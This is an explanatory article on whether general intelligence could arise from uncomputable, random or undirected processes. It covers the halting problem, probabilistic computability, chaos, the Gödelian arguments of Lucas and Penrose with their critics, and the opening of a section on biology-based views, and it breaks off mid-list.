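# Whether general intelligence could arise from a non-algorithmic or unpredictable process, and how far off that is

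## What counts as non-algorithmic or unpredictable

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out the broad range of mental tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Most work on artificial intelligence (AI) rests on the assumption that a computer running a suitable program could have it. Some physicists, philosophers and biologists disagree. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks human understanding depends on physics that no computer can imitate. Others think that only a living body can have general intelligence, or that it has to arise, as it did in evolution, from an undirected process whose results nobody can foresee.

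The disagreement matters for AI risk because it affects how much warning people would get. If general intelligence needs only more of the engineering companies already do, outsiders can track chips, spending and test scores. If it needs an unknown physical effect, someone has to discover the effect and then build a device that uses it, which would probably take years and produce evidence others could notice. An undirected process is harder to monitor because it has no blueprint to inspect, and the first sign of success may be the finished system.

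People debating this question tend to confuse "non-algorithmic" with "unpredictable", so they can mistake a good argument for one as support for the other. The mathematics that distinguishes them is mostly old and not very hard.

### Algorithms and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that a machine can follow step by step. Alan Turing made this idea precise in 1936 with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes it as an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, with a head that scans one cell at a time and a finite list of rules. Under each rule, a machine in state q that reads symbol s takes action a and goes into state q′. The action is to write something in the cell or to move the head one cell left or right. When no rule applies, the machine halts.

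Turing machines are simple, but one of them can imitate any other by reading its rule list. Every common programming language computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. So does Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four fixed rules. What counts as an algorithm therefore doesn't depend on which of these systems is used to define it.

Turing based his 1936 model of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper, which is what "computer" meant at the time. He argued that such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols and "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The Church–Turing thesis, in its original form, is the claim that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by following a fixed procedure. It leaves open whether all human thinking follows a fixed procedure.

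A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. A machine that can check proofs can also find them, slowly, by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and keeping the ones that are proofs. So a formal system amounts to an algorithm for listing theorems. This is why Gödel's theorem, that any consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some truths, comes up so often in arguments about minds.

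Some problems have no algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program D always printed the correct answer. Someone could then write a program C that takes the text of any program, uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if D prints "halts" and stopping if D prints "runs forever". When C is given its own text, it stops only if D printed "runs forever" and loops only if D printed "halts", so D is wrong either way. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D cannot exist.

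If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it long enough. The difficulty is in confirming that a program never halts, because however long it has been running, it might still halt later.

A problem is uncomputable when no single program answers every case of it correctly. Programs can still settle many halting questions, and for any finite list of questions, a program with the answers written into it gets them all right. As Bédard notes, every finite set is decidable. A person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so some program would print the same answers, though nobody could say beforehand which one. No record of a mind's behaviour can therefore show by itself that the mind is uncomputable. The claim has to be about what the mind could do with unlimited time and paper, or about the physics inside it.

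### Four meanings of "non-algorithmic"

Somebody who calls a mind or a process non-algorithmic may have any of these in mind:

| Sense | What it means | Example | Can a computer do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine gets it right in every case | The halting problem | No |
| Random | The same start can lead to different results | A cell catching or missing a drifting food particle | Yes, with the same odds |
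| Written by nobody | Evolution or training produced it, without a designer | A circuit found by an evolutionary search | Nothing in the origin prevents it |
| Computable but unpredictable | A program can produce the result, but nobody can get it without running the steps | The Game of Life, over long runs | Yes, by running the steps |

Only an uncomputable process is beyond a computer in principle. Penrose's position depends on this strong sense of "non-algorithmic". Many others who doubt that programs can think turn out to rely on one of the weaker senses.

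Smith's position paper *Artificial general intelligence* clearly appeals to randomness. It treats even a paramecium, a single-celled pond animal, as a candidate for general intelligence because the animal copes with a changing environment. When a food particle touches its membrane, the cell takes the particle in only if the reactive parts of two large molecules happen to meet before the jostling water carries it off. On Smith's account, this kind of chance also operates at every higher level. It makes the organism respond differently to nearly identical events, and the responses that turn out well become more likely in future. Digital logic lacks this source of variety because it always gives the same result for the same data.

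This may well be right about how simple animals adapt. It does not show that computers cannot be intelligent, and Smith does not quite say that it does. Smith asks whether adding noise to a deterministic system would work as well, and suggests that what matters is being able to try different behaviours and reward the better ones. A program with a source of random numbers can do that.

Whether anything in nature is uncomputable is a question for physics. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes three versions of this thesis, from weakest to strongest. The modest version covers only systems that themselves compute. The bold version covers every physical system and holds that a Turing machine can simulate its behaviour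 to any desired precision. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a form of the bold version in 1985. The "super-bold" version adds that an algorithm can also answer every further question about a system's behaviour, such as whether the solar system is stable.

The bold version is the one that matters for building a mind. A computer might be able to simulate the planets' motion to any desired accuracy, for any chosen length of time, even if no algorithm can determine whether they will stay in their orbits forever. The same would be true of a simulated brain, and people could talk to it without knowing what it would do over an infinite future. Copeland and colleagues regard the bold thesis as an empirical hypothesis that may or may not be true. They know of no empirical evidence against it, although theorists have described hypothetical machines that would violate it, including one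 near a rotating black hole.

### What a coin adds

No algorithm determines how a fair coin will land, at least on the usual idealisation. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a computer with such a coin cannot compute more than a computer without one. Their theorem concerns sets whose members a machine can list one by one, and *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) presents it as a predecessor of a better-known theorem that Gerald Sacks published in 1963.

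Both rest on the same idea. Suppose a program flips coins and gives the right answer to each question with probability at least two thirds. A machine without a coin can instead go through every possible sequence of flips, in order of length. Each time the program would stop with an answer after exactly k flips, the machine adds the probability of those flips, (1/2)^k, to that answer's total. The right answer's total must eventually pass one half, and no wrong answer's total can, because it is at most one third. The machine prints the first answer whose total passes one half.

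Sacks's theorem holds even when the probability of success is far below two in three. As *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) explains, random choices do not enlarge the set of computable functions even if the program needs only some positive probability of success. Roughly, if the program has any chance of computing the whole function correctly, then after some opening run of flips its chance is better than one half, and a programmer could write that run into the machine as a fixed list.

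The theorems are about what a machine can compute, and speed is another matter. Thirty flips already make about a billion sequences to try.

An endless series of coin flips is almost certainly uncomputable. All programs can be numbered, and each prints at most one endless sequence, so the chance that the coin matches any of them is zero. A machine with a coin therefore produces something that no Turing machine produces, but nobody can choose what it will be or make it answer a given question. Randomness doesn't provide the kind of uncomputability that would help a mind, because a mind that solved the halting problem would have to get particular answers right.

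The 1956 result covers fair coins and any coin whose bias is a computable number, but not coins with an uncomputable bias. One such coin would have a probability of heads that, written in binary, has a 1 in the nth place if the nth program halts and a 0 if it does not. An experimenter could estimate the bias by flipping the coin many times and counting heads, then read off answers to the halting problem with a small chance of error. The error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so the nth digit needs something like 4^n flips, which is about a million for the tenth digit and about 10^30 for the fiftieth.

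A useful coin would need a bias that stays constant to unlimited precision and encodes the answers to a known problem, and nobody knows of a physical quantity like that. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable, so if physical quantities were perfectly exact, an ordinary bent coin would probably have an uncomputable bias too, but its digits would not encode useful information.

### Forecasts that fail and universes that cannot be run

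A process can be unpredictable without involving chance. One example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879, and it keeps fluctuating without settling down.

If the starting value is slightly wrong, each step multiplies the small error by 4 − 8x, ignoring the sign. This shrinks the error near the middle of the range and almost quadruples it near the ends, but over a long run the typical factor is 2. An initial error of 10^-10 therefore grows to about 2^n × 10^-10 after n steps. Since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, the error after 33 steps is about 0.86, nearly the width of the whole range, and the forecast is useless. Better measurement helps very little, because each extra decimal place in the starting value extends the forecast by only a little over three steps. Thirty correct decimal places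 would carry it to about step 100.

But the rule is one line long and computable. A program given the exact starting value can compute every later value to any accuracy. A forecaster can't do this because they don't know the starting value exactly.

Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, draws a distinction that matters for minds, between predicting what a chaotic system will do and simulating something it could do. Small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, which gives their behavior an "effective randomness", but a simulation of one still produces outcomes that the physics would allow. The unpredictability is a serious problem for a weather forecaster, who needs to know the actual weather, but it may be no problem for someone who wants only a realistic example. Quantum theory makes forecasting harder still, since even a perfect solution of its equations gives only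 probabilities.

Penrose is not fully convinced that ever finer approximation can deal with chaos in general. But to build something that thinks as people do, engineers seem to need only a system that behaves as some possible person might, not one that predicts what a particular person will say. Even a great deal of chaos in the brain would therefore not by itself prevent them from building it.

*Fearful symmetry* (2013), Prospect's report on one of Penrose's talks, mentions an imaginary universe whose rules he would represent with tiles. The rules are well defined, but nobody can use them to find out what will happen before it happens.

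This is based on the tiling problem, which is to decide whether copies of a given finite set of tile shapes can cover an endless floor without gaps or overlaps. In 1966 Robert Berger showed that no algorithm solves the problem for every set. His teacher, the logician Hao Wang, had conjectured in 1961 that any set able to cover the floor could do so in a repeating pattern. That would have made an algorithm possible: try larger and larger patches until either a repeating block turns up (yes) or some patch proves impossible to fill (no). But Berger found a set of more than 20,000 tiles that can cover the floor but only without repeating. Now imagine a universe whose state at each moment specifies a set of tiles, and whose next state depends on whether that set can cover the floor. Such a universe is deterministic, because each set either can or cannot cover the floor, but no computer could run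 it.

A version in Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* uses the halting problem directly and is easier to write down. As klen retells it on a physics forum, in *Computability in classical physics*, two whole numbers (m, n) give the state of the universe. If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input m, the next state is (m + 1, n). If it runs forever, the next state is (n + 1, m). So the universe goes from (5, 2) to (6, 2) if the machine halts on input 5 and to (3, 5) if it doesn't, and no program can determine whether the machine halts for every input.

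Unlike the one-line map, Penrose's universe has no small error to grow. Its present state is a pair of whole numbers, which an observer can know exactly. But no program can apply its rule. A programmer could try to approximate it by letting the machine run for a million steps and then guessing that it will never halt, but some guess would eventually be wrong, and from then on the simulated history would be one that the law forbids. There is no reason to think our own universe works like this. The example shows only that a process can be deterministic without being computable, so a mind could in principle obey strict laws and still be impossible for any computer to simulate.

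Computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it, lies between these two cases. A chaotic process can still be reducible. The one-line map is chaotic, but its value after n steps is sin²(2^n θ), where θ is the angle whose sine is the square root of the starting value. With enough digits of the starting value, one can therefore jump straight to step 1,000. The map is unpredictable in practice when that value is measured imperfectly.

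Some processes have no shortcuts, as can be shown by adding a time limit to the halting proof. Suppose a forecasting program could always tell, in far fewer than t steps, whether a given program will have stopped by step t. Then a program could run the forecast on itself and do the opposite before the time is up. So no forecaster can be right about all programs and also much faster than the programs it forecasts. The same limit applies even to some very simple systems. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, recount how Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell updates by looking at itself and its neighbours, can imitate any Turing machine, so no drastic shortcut can work for all its starting patterns. A particular question about a particular system may still have a shortcut, as it does for the map, and proving that none exists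 is usually very hard.

Inspecting a program's code instead of running it does not always reveal what the program will do. Rice's theorem, which Bédard derives from the halting problem, rules out an algorithm that decides for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do. For example, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program only adds one to its input. Engineers can test a particular program and sometimes prove things about it, but an intelligent program could still surprise its makers even if it were entirely algorithmic.

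### How an intelligence arises and how it works

How an intelligence came about and how it works are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. For example, an intelligence that nobody wrote may or may not be computable.

Wolpert and Korbel make a related distinction between constructed computers, such as laptops, and non-constructed ones, such as brains, cells and ant colonies. An engineer who builds a laptop decides in advance which voltages stand for which symbols. Nobody did that for a brain, so a scientist has to infer or impose a decoding. Under different decodings, the same physical system performs different computations, often infinitely many. Whether the brain runs an algorithm therefore depends partly on how one chooses to decode it. A better question is whether a Turing machine could reproduce what the brain does, which doesn't depend on who, if anyone, designed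 the brain.

Adrian Thompson, for example, used an evolutionary search to configure a chip with rewritable wiring, scoring each configuration by how the real chip performed. According to Smith, the winning configuration relied on cross-talk, which is stray influence between parts of the chip that are supposed to be independent. Engineers can usually ignore the transistors and think only about the logic built on them, but that would have failed here. The same logic might well not have worked on another chip. A faithful simulation would have to include the stray electrical effects, which is more work, but nothing suggests that those effects are uncomputable.

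The search that found the circuit can be a program too. A machine can copy, vary and score candidates, and by the 1956 theorem the random variation doesn't expand what the machine can compute. So an undirected process can run on a computer and produce an algorithm that nobody wrote. In theory, a directed process could also produce something non-algorithmic. If uncomputable physics existed, technicians following ordinary instructions might build a device that exploited it.

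Arguments from evolution to uncomputable minds therefore have a gap. Human brains evolved without a designer or a plan, but that leaves open whether a program could do what they do. An undirected origin does mean that there is no specification. People who evolve or train a circuit have to test it to find out what it can do, whereas engineers who design one know beforehand what it is for.

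## The view that human understanding cannot be computed

The best-known argument that the mind is uncomputable starts from two theorems in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. "Uncomputable" is meant here in the strong sense that no Turing machine could prove everything a human mathematician can. The philosopher John Lucas gave the argument its classic form in 1961, and Penrose has defended versions of it since 1989. Most logicians think it fails, but they disagree about where, and Penrose's latest version is hard to answer.

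### Gödel's two theorems

Let F be a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms include the principle of induction and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the number after y. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any such F, Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic that, if F is consistent, is true but cannot be proved in F.

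1. Give every formula, and every finite list of formulas, its own whole number. Claims about formulas and proofs then become claims about numbers.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so some arithmetical formula holds of two numbers y and x exactly when y is the number of a proof in F of sentence number x. F can work out each particular case.
3. Some formulas have a blank that takes a number. Let d(n) be the number of the sentence that results from putting n into the blank of formula number n. Calculating d(n) is mechanical too.
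4. Write the formula "no number is the number of a proof in F of sentence d(x)", where x marks the blank. This formula has a number of its own. Call it a.
5. Put a into the blank. The result is the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F).

G(F) means that F has no proof of the sentence numbered d(a). d(a) is the number of the sentence you get by putting a into formula number a, and that sentence is G(F) itself. So G(F) is true exactly when F does not prove it.

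Suppose F proved G(F). The proof would have some number p, and F could also prove, by calculation, that p is the number of a proof of sentence d(a). F would then have proved both that no such number exists and that p is one. A consistent F therefore never proves G(F). Since that is all G(F) means, G(F) is true. This is the core of the first incompleteness theorem.

The second theorem follows because the last paragraph uses only fairly elementary reasoning about numbers, which can be carried out in F. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved Con(F), the formula stating that no number is the number of a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove G(F) in one more step. A consistent F cannot prove G(F), so it cannot prove Con(F) either.

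A stronger system can often prove the consistency of a weaker one. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves Con(PA). It cannot prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can, and the pattern continues with each higher order. Seeing that PA is consistent is therefore not evidence that the mind is uncomputable, because a machine using a stronger system can prove the same thing. An argument against all machines has to work for every formal system F.

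G(F) and Con(F) are each equivalent to the claim that a particular computation never halts. For Con(F), the computation searches all the proofs in F for one that ends in 0 = 1. If a consistent F proves a claim of this kind, called a never-halts statement below, the claim is true. If it were false, the computation would halt, and its steps would give a proof in F that it halts, making F inconsistent.

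### Gödel's either-or

Gödel's own conclusion, in a lecture of 1951, was more guarded than those of his successors. It concerns an idealised mind, roughly a mathematician with unlimited time and paper who makes no slips. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the reasoning:

1. Everything the idealised mind can prove is true.
2. Suppose some Turing machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that this mind can prove.
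3. The machine's formal system then proves only truths, so it is consistent, and by the first theorem it misses some truth.
4. The mind cannot prove that truth either, since it proves the same things as the machine. Nor can it prove the negation, which is false.
5. So either no Turing machine matches the idealised mind, or some arithmetical questions are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no proof a human could ever conceive would settle them.

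Gödel called this either-or claim a "mathematically established fact" and said both alternatives might be true. He believed that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he didn't think he could prove either. He accepted that one finite rule might generate everything people find evident in mathematics. In that case, people could never know with mathematical certainty that all the rule's results were correct, and they would wrongly think their minds had no limits because they couldn't fully understand how their minds worked.

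Koellner confirms that the either-or is a theorem once the assumptions are explicit. He uses EAT, a formal theory in which the logician William Reinhardt had already proved it. EAT contains PA, standard rules for truth, and rules for what the idealised mind can prove. Under these rules, the mind knows every law of logic and can draw consequences from what it knows. It proves only truths, and when it can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it.

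This is a very generous picture of a mind. Most laws of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, so no person could read them. Koellner grants these assumptions deliberately, because an argument that fails even with their help is very weak. But they make the debate about what people could do in principle, which is quite different from what an engineer would have to imitate.

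### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claims to establish that the mind is not a machine, without Gödel's alternative.

1. Any machine that does arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A mind can see that G(F) is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Turing had already objected that beating one machine is a petty triumph, since another machine could always answer the question that the first could not. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to beat every machine at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must name a particular machine, and whichever one they name will have a Gödel sentence.

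One objection to Lucas is that a machine could add its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on forever. Lucas answers that the new machine still has a finite description, so it has another Gödel sentence and the mind can outdo it again. He is right that there is another Gödel sentence, but it is less clear that the mind can always outdo the machine. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, recounts how Turing continued the process beyond the first infinite series, through further infinite stages. Every true statement that a program never halts appears at some stage, but no algorithm fixed in advance can carry the process through all the stages. Lucas simply assumes that a mind would never get stuck at one of them.

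Premise 3, that a mind can see that G(F) is true, has a more basic problem. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can itself prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)", so seeing that much gives a person no advantage over F. The person would also have to know that F is consistent, and there is little reason to think anyone could know this if F is as complicated as a human brain.

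Even for a simple-looking system, it can be hard to tell whether it is consistent. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a never-halts statement, so if it were false, PA could verify a counterexample and the combined system would be inconsistent. Knowing that the system is consistent therefore means knowing that the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew this when Koellner wrote. A mind that could tell whether each F was consistent could answer every never-halts question. No algorithm can do that, so Lucas cannot assume at the start that the mind can.

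Lucas anticipated some of this. He says the machine is supposed to be a model of us, so it is consistent if we are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorems would not apply. Lucas replies that an inconsistent system proves every statement, while people are selective about what they assert and withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He calls people "not so much inconsistent as fallible" and compares their mistakes to the occasional malfunctions of a sound machine.

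That seems a fair description of mathematicians, but the argument still fails. Even if people know that they are consistent, they can conclude that F is consistent only if they also know that F is the system they run on, and Lucas offers no way for them to find that out. He can properly assert only "if I am F, then G(F) is true".

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a narrower result than Lucas claimed by assuming that the AI system is accurate, an assumption Lucas lacks. Their proof concerns a system, A, that judges whether programs always halt and may answer "don't know". As in the halting proof, they construct a program that runs A on the program's own text and loops forever only if A answers "halts". If A never makes a false claim, it cannot answer "halts", so the program stops. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can therefore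 prove that the program halts, but A can never give that answer. A second machine with A's accuracy as an axiom could produce the same proof, so Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim a gap between people and machines in general.

### Penrose and the shared methods of mathematicians

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose tries to close the gap in Lucas's argument by appealing to how mathematics works as a shared activity.

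1. Mathematicians can convince one another, so if they judge proofs by an algorithm, it is in effect the same algorithm for all of them.
2. They do not follow obscure rules on authority. They can reduce each step of a proof to something they see to be right.
3. So if they used an algorithm, they could come to know that it was sound, meaning that it yields only truths.
4. They could then see that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm could not establish.
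5. So they do not use an algorithm.

Chalmers argues that transparent proofs need not come from a transparent algorithm. A program that captured human reasoning might be a simulation of an entire brain, which processes a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. A logician could convert it into axioms and rules, but the "rules" might be about as complicated as the brain. Mathematicians can check every line of a proof without understanding the machinery that lets them check it. Chalmers and Koellner both accept Penrose's more careful statement that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm", which leaves open that they use a sound one without being able to know that it is sound.

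Penrose (1996), answering nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, grants that an evolved algorithm could logically underlie mathematical understanding, but finds the idea far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to handle questions beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and answering those would not have helped our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand. This counts against a special-purpose mathematics program in the brain, but a general capacity could also be computable, and could work in mathematics without having evolved for it.

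Penrose has another reply for people who hope to build a mathematical robot. Even if nobody can read the finished robot's network, its builders would know the learning procedures that produced it. He argues that they could in principle use those procedures to work out the formal system of everything such robots would ever assert with complete confidence, and that the robots could then apply Gödel's theorem to it. The obvious objection is that the robots sometimes make mistakes. Penrose answers that people and robots can both correct their mathematical errors, and that the ideal standard they use to do so is what matters. His argument then depends on the idealised mind again. A fallible program could approach the same ideal without ever having a complete and error-free list of what it would accept.

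Feferman was convinced of "the extreme implausibility of a computational model of the mind", but he found that Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. He lists several technical errors, including Penrose's claim that adding the Gödel sentence G(F) to a consistent system F always gives a consistent system. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent because PA cannot prove its own consistency, but adding the system's Gödel sentence produces a contradiction. Feferman didn't think these errors defeated Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections.

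Feferman's deeper complaint is about how people come to trust a formal system F. Penrose tends to suppose that they grasp what F is about, see that its axioms are true, and conclude that it is sound. Feferman replies that logicians can often reduce the consistency of F to that of another system they have better reason to trust, with no general insight into truth. As far as he could tell, all the mathematics that science uses reduces in this way to Peano arithmetic (PA). Penrose answers that he needs very little philosophy of truth, only the assumption that any statement that a computation never halts is definitely true or false. This is a reasonable answer about truth, but it does not explain how anyone could recognise that F is consistent.

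Feferman bases his own doubt about machines on how mathematicians find proofs. They use heuristics, insight and inspiration rather than generating all possible proofs in order. This is evidence against explaining their work as exhaustive search, but programs can also use heuristics, and Feferman does not prove that insight is uncomputable.

### Being a machine without knowing which

Koellner goes further than finding a hole in Lucas's and Penrose's reasoning. In EAT, with its very capable idealised mind, he separates three claims that are easy to run together:

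| Claim | Is it compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Yes, as Reinhardt proved |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine does so | Yes, as Timothy Carlson proved |
| The mind knows, of one particular Turing machine, that it does so | No, as Reinhardt proved |

So an idealised mind could be a Turing machine, and could even know that it was one, but it could not know which one. The mind in EAT also knows that it never proves a falsehood, and Gödel's second theorem seems to rule out a machine knowing this about itself.

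Whether a machine can prove its own consistency depends on how the claim is expressed. If machine 417 is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving "machine 417 is consistent". The theorem does not prevent it from proving "I am consistent", if nothing available to it shows that it is machine 417. Similarly, someone with amnesia can know that she is hungry without knowing that the person named in her passport is hungry.

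These results mean that nobody can derive "the mind is not a Turing machine" from EAT's assumptions. Koellner thinks EAT covers everything that Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly assumed. If so, their defenders need a new premise.

### Penrose's argument of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offers an argument that does not require anyone to know which system they are, or to inspect a system and judge it sound. Many early critics missed it. Restated in 1996, it runs roughly as follows, with "I am F" short for "F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians":

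1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the supposition, the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just reached G(F′) by human reasoning from the supposition that I am F. F contains all human reasoning and F′ contains the supposition, so F′ can prove G(F′).
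6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious flaws of the earlier ones. He locates the problem in step 2, where the reasoner claims to know that its own methods are sound. He constructs a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". A reasoner that keeps track of its beliefs, draws simple consequences and is certain of its own consistency can work out that believing H would lead it into a contradiction. Because it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe H. That conclusion is equivalent to H, so the reasoner now believes H and has contradicted itself. The contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that it is caused by certainty about one's own soundness, not by supposing oneself to be F.

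Penrose replies that self-trust is harmless if the reasoner judges only never-halts statements. He imagines an oracle that judges all of them correctly. It can be certain of its own reliability because a sentence like H, which is about what the oracle believes, is not a never-halts statement, so the oracle does not judge it.

That works for the oracle, which is uncomputable, but not for a program, because "this program will never output H" is a never-halts statement. This difference fits Penrose's view that mathematicians trust their methods in a way no program could. But Reinhardt's and Carlson's results show that a machine can have a good deal of trust in its own methods as long as it doesn't know which machine it is. The dispute is then about step 3, where the reasoner supposes that it is F and declares F′ sound.

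Step 3 is risky because it calls "I am F" true, and writing "I am F" in symbols already requires the word "true". Applying truth to statements about truth is how "this statement is false" produces a paradox. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, and that its premises are then inconsistent by themselves. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He does find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he argues that it succeeds only by exploiting a pathological feature of that theory.

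Gödel thought that once logicians resolved such paradoxes, they would have "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this idea with a system called DTK, in which truth and provability can apply to statements about themselves. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, but the system does prove Gödel's claim that either the mind surpasses every machine or some questions are absolutely undecidable. DTK cannot prove or refute either half of that claim, even under stronger assumptions about what the mind can prove, and Koellner gives reasons to expect the same from any plausible change to the theory of truth.

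These theorems don't prove that human understanding can be computed either. A mind could still do things that no Turing machine can, but the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

### Can a system verify its own consistency?

All of these arguments assume that Con(F) correctly expresses "F is consistent" in arithmetic. Artemov disputes this in *Provability of Consistency*, a survey from November 2026. PA's axioms cannot exclude "non-standard" numbers, which are objects larger than every ordinary whole number, and Con(PA) covers these too. But an actual proof is a finite list of formulas, so its number is ordinary. Artemov therefore replaces the single formula with an endless series stating that 0 is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 is not, that 2 is not, and so on.

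Logicians already knew that PA proves each member of the series. Artemov adds a uniform recipe for producing those proofs and a single proof in PA that the recipe always works. Given a derivation, the recipe first measures the complexity of its most complicated formula. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. The recipe uses the definition for that level to show, line by line, that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is false, it cannot be the last line.

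A trick recipe also passes the formal test, as Artemov discusses. If the given number does code a proof of 0 = 1, the recipe uses that contradiction to prove that it doesn't. Otherwise, it verifies the matter by calculation. This recipe would pass even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring the recipe to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency, and notes that choosing Con(PA) as the right formula takes informal judgement too. That is fair, but it means that the formal proof isn't enough by itself to establish consistency.

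If one accepts this form of consistency, a popular version of Lucas's argument fails, because a machine limited to PA can establish its own consistency by certifying that none of its derivations ends in a contradiction. Artemov concludes that the result undercuts the arguments of Lucas and Penrose.

Artemov's proof does not remove everything they relied on. Con(PA) and G(PA) remain unprovable in PA, and Lucas can still point to them, because he said that any difference between mind and machine would do, however trivial. But anyone who goes from Artemov's separate cases to the general statement Con(PA) has to trust that what PA proves is true. If a programmer adds that assumption to a machine as an axiom, the machine can take the same step, and it becomes a stronger machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas therefore still needs what he needed after Chalmers's objection, a reason to think that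 people are entitled to a trust no machine could have.

### What could still be built

If Penrose is right, no program would have human understanding, however its makers wrote or trained it. A program might still be very capable without it. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects and to reproduce any one piece of mind-like behaviour, though he thought no single machine could reproduce every piece.

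Penrose keeps understanding within science. He looks for its uncomputable ingredient in the gap between quantum and classical physics, where a system in several states at once settles into one of them. He suspects that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells. Chance could not supply the ingredient, as the results on coin flips showed, so he proposes that an unknown, uncomputable law determines which state the system settles into.

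No finite set of measurements could show directly that a physical law is uncomputable. Penrose compares this with determinism, which no experiment establishes directly either. Physicists call Newton's mechanics deterministic because its mathematics is deterministic, and they trust the theory because its other predictions succeed. They could come to trust an uncomputable theory in the same way, but nobody has one yet.

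Penrose's argument also leads to a stronger conclusion than he might like. Gödel's reasoning applies to a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, and again to a machine with an oracle for those machines. Penrose accepts that the missing physics would therefore have to go beyond a whole hierarchy of such oracles. By his reasoning, even a device that solved the halting problem would lack human understanding.

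Both men still accept that people might build a mind. Lucas says that a machine complex enough to answer its own Gödel question would no longer be a machine in his sense, and its makers would have created a mind by a new route. Penrose told Times Higher Education, in *The ascendancy of man*, that someone who knew how to harness the right physics could in principle make a genuinely intelligent device, which might not even be biological. He added that nobody knows how to do this, but "it certainly is not going to be via computing".

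## The view that only living things can have general intelligence

Penrose looks for the source of understanding in undiscovered physics. Some biologists and philosophers think ordinary living cells already do what no program can, without any new laws of nature. Their main evidence is improvisation, such as crows making tools out of whatever is at hand. They hold that some of what organisms do is uncomputable, which is as strong a conclusion as Penrose's, but it is doubtful that improvisation can show this.

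### The engine block and the coconut

An affordance is a use or opportunity for action that an object offers to a particular agent. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in 1966. A step, for example, offers a person a way to climb. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances and that programs cannot find them:

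1. An agent with general intelligence has to improvise. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. Its other uses depend on who is holding it, what they want and what is around them, and all of this keeps changing.
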